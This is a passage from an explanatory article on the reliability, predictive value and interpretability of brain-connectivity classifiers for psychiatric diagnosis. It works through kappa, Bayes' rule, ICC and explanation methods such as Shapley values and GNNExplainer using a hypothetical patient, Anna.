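Clinicians using their ordinary methods did far worse. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier and colleagues, 2013) tested the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Their agreement on major depression, measured by kappa, was 0.28, with a 95 percent interval of 0.20 to 0.35, and ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across the four adult sites. Kappa was 0.78 for dementia, 0.69 for autism, 0.61 for ADHD, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.46 for schizophrenia.

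If clinicians diagnose depression in 30 percent of a clinic's patients with a kappa of 0.28, then a second clinician would also diagnose it in about 50 percent of the patients whom the first diagnosed (0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70). With the kappa for dementia and the same 30 percent, the figure would be 85 percent.

Reported reliability for depression was higher under the previous edition. The criteria had not changed, but the newer trials were harder. Earlier trials often used carefully selected patients and highly trained interviewers, and sometimes had both clinicians rate a recording of one interview. The newer trials admitted patients with several conditions at once. If one clinician records depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, and another decides that post-traumatic stress disorder accounts for all the symptoms, they disagree about depression even though they heard much the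 same story. Regier and colleagues add that one assessment may not be enough for some diagnoses. A psychiatrist who sees Anna again next month will know more than either clinician in a trial.

In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) had 1,038 doctors in 19 countries diagnose written cases, without an interview. Two doctors reading the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance, and experience made no significant difference. But 88 percent recognised the single case of depression, which was written to meet the criteria. Doctors in clinics may therefore disagree about depression mostly because real symptoms fit the criteria less neatly and because patients tell different interviewers different things.

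### What unreliable labels do to a model

Poor labels put a ceiling on measured accuracy. To estimate it, suppose that half the people in a study are ill and that each clinician independently mislabels a share *e* of both the ill and the healthy. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Chance agreement is one half, and kappa simplifies to

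κ = (1 − 2*e*)²

A kappa of 0.28 then implies that each clinician mislabels about 24 percent of people. A perfect brain test scored against one clinician's diagnoses would appear only 76 percent accurate, and a test that was actually 80 percent accurate would appear about 66 percent accurate. For dementia, which has a kappa of 0.78, a perfect test would appear 94 percent accurate.

Inaccurate labels also make training less effective. Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, added random noise to traits they were predicting from functional connectivity. When the repeatability of a cognitive score fell from about 0.9 to 0.6, the share of its variation the model explained fell from 23 to 12 percent. Making up for noise took much more data. In predicting age, 652 people with accurate values gave about the same accuracy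 as the full sample of 5,000 with noisy ones. These traits were measured on a continuous scale, but mislabelled patients should weaken a classifier in the same way.

Random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample, but errors that doctors share do not. If doctors tend to overlook depression in men, a model trained on their diagnoses will learn to miss it too, and those misses will count as correct because the test labels contain the same error. The mistakes that Boberg and colleagues recorded followed patterns, with doctors often mistaking schizophrenia for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a personality disorder or bipolar disorder.

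Developers reply that research diagnoses are better than clinical ones. Yuki Sakai (酒井雄希) helped to develop the Japanese classifier and is vice-president of XNef, the company commercialising it. In *うつ病の客観的診断を目指した疾病診断用プログラム医療機器の二段階承認*, a slide presentation on the approval of depression software in Japan, Sakai says that the classifier's labels came from structured interviews, which ordinary clinics do not use. This reply is fair. Besides the kappa of 0.775 in the worked example, *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* cites a retest kappa of at least 0.75 for depression with the SCID-5, a widely used structured interview.

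However, if the interviews used by Yamashita and colleagues were repeatable enough to give a kappa of 0.775, label noise explains almost none of their classifier's errors. At that kappa, a perfect classifier would score 94 percent against the labels, and the 66 percent accuracy they measured at external sites would correspond to a true accuracy of about 68 percent.

A diagnosis can be repeatable without being valid. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever, which doctors can measure reliably although it has many causes. *Machine learning for psychiatry* argues that perfect agreement with clinical labels may not be desirable, partly because those labels are often easier to get from an interview than from a scan.

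### Healthy volunteers are the wrong comparison

Psychiatrists usually need to work out which disorder a patient has. Anna's psychiatrist already knows that something is wrong and wants to know whether it is depression, bipolar disorder or something else. According to *Diagnostic value of structural, functional and effective connectivity in bipolar disorder*, 60 percent of people with bipolar disorder are first diagnosed with ordinary depression.

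A model trained on patients and healthy volunteers may have learned only general signs of illness. Saggar and Uddin (2019), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Psychiatric Neuroimaging to Ground Diagnosis in Biology*, point out that many large studies have found brain changes common to several disorders rather than specific to one. Tsouka, Gkolfaki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Electroencephalography in Psychiatric Disease Diagnosis*, list the front of the insula among the regions that change across diagnoses. The connection that differed most in the Japanese depression classifier ran between the two insulae, so part of what the classifier detects could also be present in other illnesses.

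Suppose the classifier flags 72 percent of people with depression but also 65 percent of people with bipolar disorder. It might still separate patients from volunteers reasonably well, but it would be nearly useless for telling the two illnesses apart, because a flag would multiply the odds of depression rather than bipolar disorder by only 72/65, or about 1.1.

Direct comparisons between disorders are rarer, and their results vary widely. *AI-driven early diagnosis of specific mental disorders* describes two studies that separated bipolar disorder from depression. In one, a model correctly labelled 19 of 26 people with bipolar disorder and 20 of 26 with depression, an accuracy of 75 percent with a margin of error of about 12 points. The other, which used fMRI, reported 93 percent. Both figures call for caution, because Wang and colleagues reached only 60 percent on the same task once they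 tested all their patients.

Doctors also have to tell autism from ADHD, but most studies again compare each condition with typical development. *Multiclass classification of Autism Spectrum Disorder, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* puts all three groups into one fMRI model, which is closer to what a clinic needs. A brain scan would still have to improve on a parent questionnaire, which costs almost nothing and told autism from ADHD with about 96 percent accuracy in work the same paper cites. The groups in that work were of unequal size, which can inflate accuracy, but a 15-question version still reached an AUC of 0.89 on survey data.

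Even a model that is good at telling depression from ADHD cannot be fully right about a patient who has both, because it must choose one. *Cost efficiency of fMRI studies using resting-state vs task-based functional connectivity* (2024) used scans of 53 people with psychiatric disorders, of whom 24 had more than one diagnosis and two had five.

### From sensitivity to a probability for Anna

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags. Anna's psychiatrist needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are ill. This value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the condition.

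Call the sensitivity *s*, the specificity *c* and the prevalence *p*. A share *s* × *p* of everyone tested is ill and flagged. A further share (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*) is free of the condition but flagged anyway. Bayes' rule divides the correct flags by all the flags:

positive predictive value = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*))

The depression marker that Japan approved had a sensitivity of 72.1 percent and a specificity of 66.7 percent. The table applies those figures to 1,000 people in three settings.

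| Prevalence | Ill and flagged | Not ill but flagged | Share of flagged people who are ill | Share of cleared people who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 361 | 167 | 68 percent | 29 percent |
| 30 percent | 216 | 233 | 48 percent | 15 percent |
| 10 percent | 72 | 300 | 19 percent | 4 percent |

When one person in ten is ill, four out of five positive results from the same test are false alarms. Its specificity would have to rise from 66.7 to 98 percent, with sensitivity unchanged, for 80 percent of positive results to be correct at that prevalence.

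The adult clinics in the DSM-5 field trials found depression in 19 to 37 percent of their patients. At those rates, the positive predictive value would be 34 to 56 percent. It would be lower in general practice if fewer of the people tested were depressed. But general practice is where help with diagnosis would be most welcome. Sakai says that more than 90 percent of people with depression go to non-psychiatric doctors, who detect about half of the cases.

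These estimates are probably too optimistic. Most studies measure specificity on healthy volunteers, but patients in a clinic who don't have depression have other illnesses that may produce similar scans. If the test flagged half of these patients instead of a third, the positive predictive value at 10 percent prevalence would fall from 19 to 14 percent.

Anna's psychiatrist has already interviewed her, so the starting point is her own probability of depression rather than the clinic's average. Suppose the psychiatrist estimates it at 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.721/0.333, or about 2.2, and raises the probability to 83 percent. A negative result multiplies them by 0.279/0.667, or about 0.4, and lowers it to 49 percent. These figures assume that the scan's errors are unrelated to the interview's. A psychiatrist who was ready to treat depression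 at 70 percent would presumably still treat it at 83 percent, and at 49 percent would want to talk to Anna again before deciding.

### Whether a second scan would give the same score

If Anna went back to the scanner next week with her illness unchanged, her score should be about the same. Researchers measure this kind of repeatability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. They scan a group of people more than once and divide the variation between people by the total variation:

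ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within each person, including error)

An ICC of 1 means all the variation reflects lasting differences between people, while 0 means none of it does. Gell and colleagues give the usual scale, on which an ICC below 0.4 is poor, 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate, 0.6 to 0.8 is good, and above 0.8, the level required for clinical use, is excellent.

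Single connections have low test-retest reliability. A 2019 meta-analysis of 25 studies by Stephanie Noble and colleagues found an average ICC of 0.29. Much of the difference between Anna's insula connection and somebody else's could therefore disappear if they were scanned on another day.

A model's score can be steadier than the individual connections it combines, because adding up many connections lets some of the noise cancel. How much this helps depends on what the connections have in common. The sum of 25 connections, each with an ICC of 0.29 and unrelated errors, would have an ICC of 0.91 if they all reflected the same trait, but still only 0.29 if they reflected 25 unrelated traits. Head movement disturbs many connections at once, so its effects would not cancel.

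Age prediction is indirect evidence that whole-connectome scores can be fairly repeatable. If a score's errors are random, its correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its ICC. Rosenblatt and colleagues predicted age with a correlation of 0.80, so their scores must have had an ICC of at least 0.80², or 0.64. But brain connectivity changes a great deal with age in young people, and its link to depression is weaker.

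Sakai says the depression classifier's score is at least twice as stable as a doctor's diagnosis. Twice the field-trial kappa of 0.28 would be 0.56, which is better than the agreement between two clinicians but only moderate on the ICC scale. Stability is also easier to achieve than correctness. A person's shoe size, for example, is very stable but can't be used to diagnose depression.

When scores are only moderately repeatable, a patient near the cut-off may get a different label on a second scan. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the ICC is 0.6, a patient who scores 0.63 has about a 31 percent chance of scoring below 0.5 on a second scan and losing the label. If the ICC is 0.9, the chance is 9 percent.

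Longer scans help. If the errors in different stretches of scanning are unrelated, making a scan *k* times as long changes the ICC as follows:

new ICC = *k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

If a ten-minute scan measures a connection with a reliability of 0.29, twenty minutes would give 0.45, forty minutes 0.62 and an hour 0.71. Gell and colleagues found that shortening the scans made their predictions less accurate, as these figures would suggest. But a longer session cannot average out the effects of a bad night's sleep or anything else that lasts all day, so some of the extra scanning would have to be done on another day. Saggar and Uddin recommend collecting much more data from each person but concede that long scans are especially hard for psychiatric patients.

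A steady score would also have a drawback. If Anna recovers and her score stays at 0.63, the model may be detecting a lifelong vulnerability. That could be worth knowing, but the score would not show whether her treatment had worked.

### Which decision would change

A test has clinical utility if patients do better when their doctors use it. A score can be accurate and repeatable without meeting that standard, because the doctor might have made the same decision without it. Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and Barch (2023), in *Tailoring Psychiatric Neuroimaging to Translational Goals*, argue that brain imaging should predict the course of an illness or help choose a treatment. They contrast this with "postdiction", which clarifies symptoms and diagnoses that are already present.

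Predicting which treatment will help a patient is an attractive goal because the prediction can be checked with less reliance on diagnostic labels. Eight weeks after Anna starts a drug, a doctor can use a rating scale to measure whether she has improved. The scale is imperfect, but using it doesn't require first agreeing on what depression is.

The evidence so far is thin. Béjar-Botello, Jiménez-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic Biomarkers and Precision Psychiatry*, reviewed 30 studies of markers, including blood tests, genes and fMRI. In one fMRI study, weaker connectivity between part of the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, a region involved in fear and emotion, went with a higher chance of remission after treatment. In another, weaker connectivity of a similar kind before treatment went with a lower chance. The two studies measured connectivity at different times and may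 both be right, but a doctor could not act on them. The reviewers rated over half of the 30 studies as strong evidence, but warned that few of the findings have been replicated.

To help a doctor choose a treatment, a marker has to predict which treatment will work better for the patient, not just whether the patient will recover. Suppose 60 percent of people with a strong version of some connection recover, and 30 percent of people with a weak version do, whether they take an antidepressant or have psychotherapy. The connection predicts recovery, but it doesn't help a psychiatrist choose between the two treatments. It would help if people with the strong version did better on the drug and people with the weak version did better in therapy. Researchers can establish this only by comparing treatments among similar patients, ideally by assigning the treatments at random.

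To test whether the score helps patients recover, researchers could scan every patient and randomly choose whose doctors see the score. Because both groups would be scanned, any difference in recovery would come from doctors seeing the score. If 40 percent of patients normally recover and showing doctors the score raised that to 50 percent, the trial would need about 385 people in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

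That assumes every patient benefits. If the score changed the treatment of only one patient in five, and those patients gained the same 10 points, the overall gain would be 2 points and the trial would need roughly 25 times as many people. Developers therefore have a strong reason to start with patients whose doctors are undecided, such as people with a first episode of depression and a family history of bipolar disorder, because a result would change their treatment more often.

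### Should the scans redraw the diagnoses?

Some researchers think that matching today's diagnoses is the wrong goal. Saggar and Uddin argue that different biological problems can produce the same symptoms. If so, "depression" may cover several illnesses, and a classifier looking for one pattern shared by all patients will find only a faint average. They compare psychiatry with type 2 diabetes, which doctors diagnose and monitor largely with a blood measurement. *Why brain disease biomarkers need an approach shift*, written after its team's own disappointing attempts at classification, makes a related case and proposes looking for biological subgroups and comparing each patient with their own earlier scans.

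On this view, some of a classifier's errors deserve study. When a model labels a healthy volunteer as depressed, *Machine learning for psychiatry* suggests checking whether that person has mild symptoms or a life history similar to the patients'. There is also some encouragement in the conditions that moved out of psychiatry after researchers found a physical cause. Sakai's examples include neurosyphilis, after 1913, and a form of encephalitis in which antibodies attack receptors in the brain, after 2007.

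Those successes, however, began with a bacterium and an antibody, which anyone with the right equipment could test for. Subgroups drawn from brain scans have been harder to reproduce. An algorithm that sorts people into groups will usually produce some, even if no distinct groups exist. Tsouka and colleagues describe an influential study that divided depression into four "biotypes" that responded differently to magnetic stimulation of the brain. When another team repeated the analysis with stricter checks, it could confirm neither the link between connectivity and symptoms nor the four groups.

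Sakai's colleagues have since reported a new set of four biotypes that generalise better across datasets. The groups appear to differ in how well they respond to SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, but Sakai acknowledges that their clinical significance is not yet established. Researchers cannot use symptoms to test whether the new groups are real, because the groups are meant to cut across symptoms. Saggar and Uddin recommend judging such groups by treatment outcomes, among other things.

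Until researchers do that, a biotype would be less useful to Anna's psychiatrist than the old diagnosis. For decades, drug trials have recruited people who met the criteria for depression, however loosely those criteria fit the biology. A psychiatrist can look up how these people fared on each antidepressant, but there is no comparable record for a new biotype.

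## Explaining the models, and whether the explanations hold up

Suppose the software also reports that weak connectivity between the left and right insula was the main reason for Anna's score of 0.63. Many researchers hope that explanations like this will help bring brain-network classifiers into clinics. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Tewari, Le and colleagues, 2025), a review of models for dementia, lists lack of interpretability, limited robustness and scarce data among the obstacles to clinical use.

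The added line could mislead Anna's psychiatrist even if the software works as designed. A connection can influence a model's output without being related to the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that most explanation methods are designed to find what influences the model, while users often assume that the explanations describe the disease.

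### What each method reports

Gradient saliency calculates how fast a trained model's output would change if each connection in one person's connectome became slightly stronger, which gives one slope per connection. In a linear model like the Japanese depression classifier, the slope of the probability *p* is the connection's weight multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). For Anna, that multiplier is 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23. Another patient's slopes are the same weights with a different multiplier, so the ranking of connections is the same for everyone. The slopes also shrink as the probability approaches 0 or 1. At a probability of 0.99, the multiplier is only 0.01, so even connections that raised the probability a lot get small slopes.

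Integrated gradients, a refinement, compares the patient with a baseline connectome. It moves in small steps from the baseline to the patient, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies that average by the difference between the two:

contribution = (patient's value − baseline value) × average slope

Chan and colleagues suggest using the average healthy connectome as the baseline. Suppose Anna's insula connection is 0.10, the healthy average is 0.40 and the connection's weight in the sum *s* is −4. The connection then contributes (0.10 − 0.40) × −4 = +1.2, which counts towards depression. With a baseline of zero, it contributes 0.10 × −4 = −0.4, which counts against depression. Both calculations are correct, so a psychiatrist needs to know the baseline to interpret the number.

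Shapley values come from game theory. The software starts with every connection hidden, reveals them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. A connection's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the model's output for Anna and the baseline output, which makes them easy to present. But 25 connections can already be hidden and revealed in 33.5 million combinations. For 71,631 connections, the number of combinations has more than 21,000 digits, so the software has to approximate the values.

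It also has to replace a hidden connection with something, usually a value from other people, and the result may be a connectome that no brain could produce. If region 1 correlates at 0.9 with region 2, and region 2 at 0.9 with region 3, then regions 1 and 3 must correlate at 0.62 or more. Replacing that third value with 0.2 from another person's scan creates an impossible connectome, and the model's output for it may mean little.

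A transformer or graph attention network produces attention weights while it processes the scan, so they need no extra calculation. The weights show how much information each region took from the others, but not whether a connection raised or lowered the score, and later layers may discard that information. Chan and colleagues summarise research on language models which found that quite different attention patterns can lead to the same prediction. In a graph attention network for Parkinson's disease, the weights varied significantly between attention heads (sets of weights computed in parallel), and it is unclear how to combine them.

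GNNExplainer takes a trained graph network and one person's graph, and searches for a small subgraph that preserves the network's output. It uses an adjustable mask to fade parts of the graph in or out, and tunes the mask so that the prediction from what remains matches the original as closely as possible. Chan and colleagues note that the subgraph has to be connected, although a disease might affect separate parts of the brain. Another subgraph might preserve the output just as well.

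This method has a further problem with connectomes. Removing the link between the left and right insula stops the model from passing information along it, but the correlation between the two regions usually remains in their rows of the connectome, which the model takes as input. A subgraph of important links therefore doesn't show which correlations the model used, unless the method also masks those rows.

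None of these methods can show that a connection causes the illness. A standard graph network learns whatever pattern best predicts the label, whether it comes from biology or from hospital practice (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025, *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*). Even a perfect explanation of such a model would not tell Anna's psychiatrist whether strengthening her insula connection would make her feel better. Some newer networks try to learn causes, but Mesinovic and colleagues warn of "causal-washing", the use of causal language without rigorous evidence.

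### When connections share a signal

Some of the trouble is easiest to see in an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose depression weakens two connections, A and B, which always have the same value. Measure each as the number of standard deviations below the healthy average, and let Anna be 1 below on both. Three linear models give every patient exactly the same score:

| Model | Anna's sum | Credit to A | Credit to B |
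|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 2A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *s* = A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *s* = 2B | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the credits in the table when the baseline is the healthy average. These credits describe each model correctly. But if the hospital uses the first model, Anna's psychiatrist will read that A is the problem and B is irrelevant, even though depression has weakened both equally.

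The weights add up to 2 in all three models, so the LASSO penalty doesn't determine which one training will produce. With real data, A and B would differ slightly, and chance differences in the training sample would decide which one the model kept. Yamashita and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting the model repeatedly, which gives both members of such a pair a chance to appear.

The opposite error is also possible, where a connection gets credit without carrying any disease signal. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a two-variable case that translates easily to the brain. Let connection 1 contain a disease signal *d* plus an effect of head movement *m*, and let connection 2 contain only *m*. The best model subtracts one from the other:

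(*d* + *m*) − *m* = *d*

If Anna's disease signal is 0.3 and her movement effect is 0.2, connection 1 is 0.5 and connection 2 is 0.2. The model subtracts the second from the first and recovers 0.3 exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so connection 2 looks as important as connection 1, although connection 2 has nothing to do with depression.

Statisticians call connection 2 a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the more familiar example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may use age to correct the reading, which makes age appear to matter to the disease. According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), explanation methods don't distinguish a suppressor from a confounder. An auditor who saw a movement-related connection near the top of the list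 might therefore conclude that the model was exploiting head movement when it was in fact correcting for it.

The Haufe transformation, which Haufe and colleagues published in 2014, deals with suppressors in linear models. It takes the weights and the training connectomes, and calculates how each connection varies with the model's output *s*:

pattern for a connection = covariance of the connection with *s* / variance of *s*

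In the movement example, the output equals *d*. If disease and movement are unrelated, connection 1 gets a pattern value of 1 and connection 2 gets 0, which is correct for the disease. In the example with A and B, each connection gets 0.5 whichever of the three models the hospital has.

That result also shows the method's weakness. The model *s* = 2A does not use B, but the method gives B half the credit. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) shows that the transformed weights depend on the original ones only through the model's predictions, so a model that ignores whole areas of the brain can produce the same map as one that uses them. The Haufe pattern is also the same for every patient, so it suits a researcher studying depression better than a doctor who wants to know why Anna scored 0.63.

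### Testing an explanation

Nobody knows which connections a psychiatric disorder changes, so researchers can't judge whether an explanation is correct. They can still check it for properties that any good explanation should have, but only six of the 65 graph-network studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed used an objective measure to do so.

Researchers often test an explanation for faithfulness, meaning whether the model depends on the highlighted connections, by deleting those connections and measuring how much the output changes. But a scan with deleted connections looks like nothing in the training data, so the model may fail because the input is strange. Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, tested a neural network that predicts scores on two cognitive tests from the connectome.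 They note that deleting all the connections of one large brain network could make the model's predictions worse than giving everyone the average score, which losing information alone should not do.

Retraining the model after the deletion avoids this problem, because the new model learns to work without the missing connections. If accuracy falls, the deleted connections contained information that the rest of the connectome lacks. If it doesn't fall, the explanation may still have been faithful. In the example above, deleting A and retraining the model *s* = 2A would produce *s* = 2B, with no loss of accuracy, although the original model relied only on A. Researchers therefore need both versions of the test, since deletion alone measures how much a particular model uses the connections, while retraining measures whether the remaining ones can replace them.

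Explanations should also be stable, meaning that two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights should give similar ones. *GRAFT* (2026) measured this on graphs unrelated to the brain, dividing the number of features that appear in both explanations by the number that appear in either. The result ranged from 0.11 to 1.00, depending on the dataset and the type of network. At 0.11, two lists of 20 features would have only about four in common. But a perfect score can be meaningless. A method that picked the most frequent features scored 1.00 every time, because its choice didn't depend on the model.

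For Anna, the important kind of stability is whether a second scan would produce the same explanation. Bhat and colleagues measured this with data from 875 people in a long-running study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. They trained their neural network on 611 people and kept 132 for testing. To explain a prediction, they deleted each of seven large brain networks in turn and recorded how much the predicted score changed. They ranked the seven networks for each person by the size of this change, then compared rankings on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

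| Rankings compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Odd and even images from the same scan | 0.95 |
| Same person, scans typically two years apart | 0.61 to 0.62 |
| Different people | 0.46 to 0.47 |

The figure of 0.95 is less reassuring than it looks, because the odd and even images were taken moments apart and filtering had removed the fast changes, leaving two halves that were almost the same data. Comparing the other two rows is more informative. It shows that most of the agreement between a person's two scans would remain if the second scan came from a stranger. An explanation that seemed to be about Anna would therefore mostly describe what the model does with everybody.

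The study may understate how personal explanations can be. Some participants' brains probably changed over the two years, and the repeat scans did not receive the scanner correction that the training scans had. The model was also weak, explaining only 5 to 9 percent of the variation in test scores, and a better one might depend more on individual differences. Still, Bhat and colleagues ran a check that very few explanation studies include, and anyone selling patient-level explanations ought to repeat it on scans taken a week or two apart.

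*The Transition From Homogeneous to Heterogeneous Machine Learning in Neuropsychiatric Research* (Zhao, Nooner and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect that explanations won't be specific to each person. Most models learn one pattern for the whole population, so explaining them tends to recover group differences that an ordinary statistical test could have found. The paper adds that if a model is 70 percent accurate, the markers in its explanation don't apply to about 30 percent of new people. The true share could be larger, because a model would also be 70 percent accurate if its pattern fitted only 40 percent of people and it got half of the rest right by chance.

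Different explanation methods should also agree, but on brain data they often don't. Among the depression studies that Chan and colleagues list, three used data on 1,604 people from the same Chinese collection and the same 116-region atlas, but different models with different built-in explanation methods. The three studies reported no connection in common. One reported connections of the left gyrus rectus, at the base of the frontal lobe, another links between matching regions on the two sides of the brain, and the third connections of the left middle temporal gyrus.

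More encouragingly, one study of 2,498 people found stronger connectivity between the left and right thalamus in depression across most of its datasets and explanation methods. That result deserves more confidence than a finding from a single model, though it concerns depressed people as a group.

### Agreement with earlier research

Instead of running such tests, researchers in most studies check whether earlier papers have linked the highlighted regions to the disorder. If so, they take this as support for the model. Chan and colleagues call the practice subjective and inconsistent.

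For depression, almost any brain region would have support from earlier papers. The 20 depression studies in their review together implicated all four lobes of the cortex, the insula, thalamus, caudate, putamen, pallidum, amygdala, hippocampus, cerebellum and brainstem. If earlier papers had linked 90 percent of all regions to depression, five regions chosen at random would all have support 59 percent of the time. Even if a sound explanation always passed this check, passing would multiply the odds that the explanation was sound by only 1/0.59, or 1.7.

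In a schizophrenia study from the same review, for example, GNNExplainer highlighted the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities with no neuronal activity to correlate. The model may have picked up noise or head movement. But enlarged ventricles are also among the best-known anatomical findings in schizophrenia, so a researcher could easily find support for the explanation in the literature.

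Agreement among the new studies is better evidence, but it is limited. Across 42 studies of autism, Chan and colleagues found no connection that matched exactly between studies. The precuneus, superior temporal gyrus, thalamus, prefrontal cortex and cingulate cortex were each named in more than three studies. Some of this repetition is probably due to chance. If 25 studies each named five of 116 regions at random, two or three regions would still appear in at least four studies. The precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, appeared too often for chance to be a good explanation. However, at least six of the analyses that named it used ABIDE, so their participants were largely the same people.

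The lack of matching connections across studies doesn't prove that the explanations are wrong, either. Studies use different atlases and often publish only their top few connections out of thousands, so two sound models could easily produce lists that don't overlap. Chan and colleagues recommend publishing every feature's score in a spreadsheet, which would let others compare the full rankings.

### Is a black box needed?

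On current evidence, a simple model usually performs about as well as a complex one, and using it would make all this testing less pressing. Logistic regression matched the best graph networks in the comparison by Han and colleagues, and none of the pretrained models that Lane and colleagues tested reliably beat it on diagnosis.

Han and colleagues also found a clue to why the best graph networks performed about as well as simpler models. Two of the strongest, BrainNetTF and NeuroGraph, have a shortcut that carries the original connectome past the steps that mix information between regions. Their accuracy stayed fairly steady as the researchers added links to the graph. Without the shortcut, it fell as links were added, as it did for the other graph networks. Much of these two models' accuracy may therefore come from the shortcut, which is the part most like a simple model.

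Complex models have an advantage because they can learn combinations, such as a weak insula connection that matters only when another connection is strong. But 71,631 connections form about 2.6 billion pairs, and data from a few hundred patients with uncertain diagnoses aren't enough to learn which pairs matter. Lane and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Their pretrained models did much better at using 16 seconds of data to recognise which of 21 tasks a person was doing in the scanner, such as listening to a story or tapping a finger. The training set for that problem had about 19,000 examples, and nobody doubted the labels.

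If a shortage of data is the reason, the balance could change with more data. Ye and colleagues trained models on between 2,585 and 63,401 recordings and found that results generally improved with more computing, and that larger models gained more from extra data. Chan and colleagues also think that readable models, which mostly capture linear relationships, will be of limited use for studying disease, and cite work in which deep learning classified it better. A developer who shares that view can test it by tuning a linear model as carefully as the deep one on the same patients. Han and colleagues found that papers proposing graph networks often omit that comparison.

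### Models built to be readable

Some researchers keep the neural network but design it to base its diagnosis on concepts a doctor would recognise. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this with ConceptNeuro, the model they present in *Interpretable Neuropsychiatric Diagnosis via Concept-Guided Graph Neural Networks*. They used GPT-4.1, a language model, to propose short descriptions of connectivity that might distinguish a disorder, such as "reduced connectivity between amygdala and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex". Software matched each description to regions in a brain atlas and discarded descriptions that were vague or repetitive. A graph neural network then scored each person on the remaining descriptions, and a final layer combined the scores into a diagnosis.

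The team tested ConceptNeuro on 7,844 children aged 9 to 11 and compared it with four ordinary graph networks. It improved all four on every disorder. With the most basic type of network, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 62.6 percent for ADHD, from 61.2 to 65.8 percent for anxiety and from 70.1 to 76.1 percent for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The team did not include a linear model in the comparison, so the gains may only bring graph networks up to the level of logistic regression.

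Specialists in neuroimaging and psychiatry also chose the concepts they considered important. The experts' top three included two of the model's top three for anxiety and one for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Among the top ten, the overlap was 70 percent for anxiety and 80 percent for obsessive-compulsive disorder. But the language model had learned from published research, and the team's prompts included terms from a database of brain-imaging studies. The experts know the same literature, so their agreement is weak evidence that the concepts are correct.

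A doctor reading the concept scores might also miss part of the reason for a diagnosis. The model's output is

output = σ(*W* × concept scores + *V* × whole-brain summary + *b*)

where *W*, *V* and *b* are learned and σ is a fixed curve. The second term sends a summary of the entire connectome straight to the diagnosis without passing through any concept. Training penalises large values of *W*, to keep the list of concepts short, but the same penalty doesn't apply to *V*, which if anything encourages the model to use the bypass. The concept scores are also less literal than their names. Each measures the similarity between two sets of numbers inside the network, so a high score for "reduced connectivity" doesn't necessarily mean that the child's connectivity is reduced.

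Replacing the concepts with random ones cut accuracy to near chance, which suggests that the concepts matter. This is puzzling, because the bypass should still have let the model do about as well as an ordinary graph network. Removing the bypass and retraining would show how much the diagnosis depends on the concepts.

Wang, Lei and colleagues describe ConceptNeuro as a research tool without clinical validation. They acknowledge that the language model it uses may supply false or incomplete concepts, and that the method assumes a disorder changes a connection in the same direction in everyone who has it.

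Han and colleagues took a more modest approach, adding a linear model to a graph attention network so that users could inspect both. On autism, the combined model had an AUC of 0.732, against 0.737 for the best existing model. When it predicted reasoning scores in more than 7,000 children, its two parts highlighted different connections. The attention weights emphasised links within established brain systems, while the linear weights were spread more evenly across the brain. Han and colleagues call the two explanations complementary, and they may be, since the two parts receive different inputs, but users are still left with two different explanations for one prediction.

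### The argument over explanation in medicine

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that a perfect explanation of a black box would be equivalent to it and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some patients, and the doctor doesn't know which. Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate when the inputs are structured and meaningful. In one example, three short rules using age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. On this view, nobody should use a black box for a serious decision if a readable model performs equally well.

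The comparisons on connectomes support Rudin on accuracy. But her argument also requires meaningful inputs, and correlations between brain regions don't yet have an agreed clinical meaning. The head-movement example also shows that even an exact list of weights can give the wrong idea about the disease. A readable model would still be useful, because a statistician could check it for errors, another hospital could reproduce it, and a regulator could see exactly what had changed in a new version.

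The philosopher Alex John London rejects the demand for explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without agreeing on why it helps. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible theories over evidence. London concludes that doctors should ask for careful proof that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific task, and that requiring explanations could deprive patients of more accurate tools.

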